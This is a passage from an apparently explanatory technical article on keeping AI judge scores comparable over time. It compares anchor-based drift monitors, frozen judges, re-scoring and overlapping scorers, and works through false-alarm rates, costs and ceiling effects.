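The new Gemini model was more lenient, and the monitor never attributed the change in scores to the system. That was an easy test, because the system alarm responds only to falling scores. The stricter prompt was a better test because it lowered the scores, which could be mistaken for a real decline in the system. The results for that prompt use a waiting period of 300 items. In half of those runs the system had also become worse. The monitor still reports only the change in the judge in such cases, so a team has to check the system again once it has a new baseline.

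Too few anchors can make the monitor misleading. On HelpSteer2, with 50 anchors and one anchor call for every 20 items, it misclassified 48 of 60 artificial judge changes as system changes, because the system alarm went off long before the anchors had provided enough evidence.

On HelpSteer2, the monitor with the 300-item waiting period cost 68–71% as much as having the strong judge score everything, with anchor calls accounting for about 20 percentage points of that. A cheaper version cost 21% but missed most declines in the system. A team with a million replies a month probably wouldn't need an anchor call for every five replies. Detecting the more lenient Gemini took about 100 anchor calls, so the team could make far fewer calls and wait longer before attributing a change in scores to the system.

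Li also tested what the paper calls the industry default, a z-test on the most recent anchor scores, repeated after every new score. It raised a false alarm on 75% of HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of TL;DR streams in which nothing had changed. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and each repetition adds another chance. With 27 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%. Li ran far more tests than that, but they overlapped heavily, so the chance of a false alarm grew more slowly. A team that tests just once a month still has a 46% chance of a false alarm over a year, unless it uses a stricter level for each test.

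Anchors go out of date too. If the company changes its refund policy, the old human grades no longer reflect what makes a good reply, and people have to grade the anchors again. Li's monitor also pools all topics, so it could easily miss a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as questions about code.

### Do held weights solve the problem?

A team that stores the weights of a generative reward model can avoid version shift, and it can reproduce each score exactly if it also preserves the hardware and software. Even then, a rise in scores does not necessarily mean that the system has improved.

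An evaluator can keep a judge fixed by storing its weights, whether or not the judge was trained for grading. A stored copy of Llama with a grading prompt is as stable as a stored model fine-tuned for grading, but a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 judge becomes unavailable when OpenAI retires GPT-4.1.

The conclusion is also too strong, because a scorer's errors depend on what it scores. Suppose a frozen scorer passes 90% of good replies and fails 70% of bad ones. If 60% of replies are good, it passes 0.9 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 66% of all replies. A year later, the bad replies have become more convincing and the scorer fails only half of them, so it passes 0.9 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 74%. The pass rate has risen by eight percentage points, although the scorer and the share of good replies haven't changed.

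Singh and colleagues found that frozen judges become less accurate on newer outputs. They trained three open models to pick the correct one of two answers, using answers from older, weaker models. On competition maths, every judge was less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models than on answers from the older ones. Some of that drop could be because stronger models' answers are harder to judge. Testing two judges on the same new answers, one trained on old answers and one on new, controls for this difficulty. Training on new answers always helped, by up to 7.6 percentage points, but the gain was small with ordinary fine-tuning and larger with a method that also uses examples of bad judgments. The judges also did worse on questions that were not in their training data. The maths results may not apply directly to chat, but they make it risky to assume that a frozen scorer stays equally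 accurate.

An anchor set can't reveal that a frozen scorer is making more errors on new replies, because the scorer gives the old anchors the same scores every time. To find these errors, people have to grade a random sample of new replies, perhaps every few months, so that the team can compare the scorer's error rates with earlier ones.

A frozen scorer can also understate improvement when some replies already have the top score. Suppose half of the replies get 10 out of 10 and the other half get 8, for an average of 9. If every reply then improves by the equivalent of one point, the 8s become 9s but the 10s can't rise, so the average goes up by only 0.5. This could plausibly happen, since Yagubyan's two judges already gave average ratings above 9. A harder rubric makes room for scores to rise again but starts a new series of scores.

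If a team compares each new version with the same old one, the win rate can't show much further progress once it nears 100%. The team can change the reference version from time to time and link the results. Suppose B beats A in 75% of comparisons and C beats B in 75%. Each result gives odds of 3 to 1. The formula that scalar reward models use multiplies these to get 9 to 1, which predicts that C would beat A 90% of the time. This assumes that one scale of quality explains all the comparisons, so the team should occasionally compare C with A directly.

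### Freezing, re-scoring and overlapping

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the old scorer | Held weights, or a hosted model that is still available | The scorer may become less accurate on new outputs |
| Re-score stored outputs with the new scorer | The old outputs and everything the scorer needs to grade them | Cost, and earlier published scores change |
| Overlap the old and new scorers | Access to both for a time | The correction may not fit outputs of a different quality |

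Freezing the scorer is the simplest way to keep a monthly chart consistent, as long as people regularly check it on new replies. A hosted model can be frozen only until the provider retires it. Even before then, using a dated version is less protection than holding the weights yourself, because the provider can still change how it runs the model.

Re-scoring puts the whole history on one scale, and it is the only method here that lets a team adopt a new scorer whose ranking differs from the old one's. Singh and colleagues' results support it for trained judges, since those trained on newer answers were nearly as accurate on old answers as judges trained on the old answers, and sometimes more accurate. Re-scoring can also be cheap if the team keeps a random sample. At 1,000 replies a month, two years of history is 24,000 replies, which would cost about $216 to score with written assessments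 from GPT-6.2 Sol at standard prices. Re-scoring all 24 million replies would cost $108,000 even at the batch price. The team should store the refund policy in force at the time with each reply, or the new judge may mark down old replies for following old rules.

In an overlap, both scorers grade the same replies before the team retires the old one. Suppose they grade 500 replies, and the new scores average 0.55 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in the differences. The standard error is 0.8/√500 = 0.036, so the 95% interval for the shift is about 0.48 to 0.62, and the team can subtract 0.55 from later averages. Errors accumulate with each replacement, so after four similar overlaps the standard error of the total correction is twice as large, or 0.072. Ferrara used a version of this method to repair comparisons across the client update, scoring samples of 150 earlier answers on the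 same day as the new ones.

A single correction works only if the shift is about the same for all replies. With an update like Gemma's, which lowered scores for weak work and raised them for strong work, a correction measured on today's replies would be wrong for next year's better ones. The overlap should include both old and new replies, and the team should check whether the shift depends on quality, because re-scoring is safer if it does.

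A practical approach is to use a frozen scorer for the monthly chart, re-score a stored sample with a newer judge about once a year, and compare both scorers with fresh human grades. A team that uses GPT-4.1 as its scorer can run it alongside a newer judge on the same replies until 14 January 2027. After that, it can only re-score its old replies with another model.
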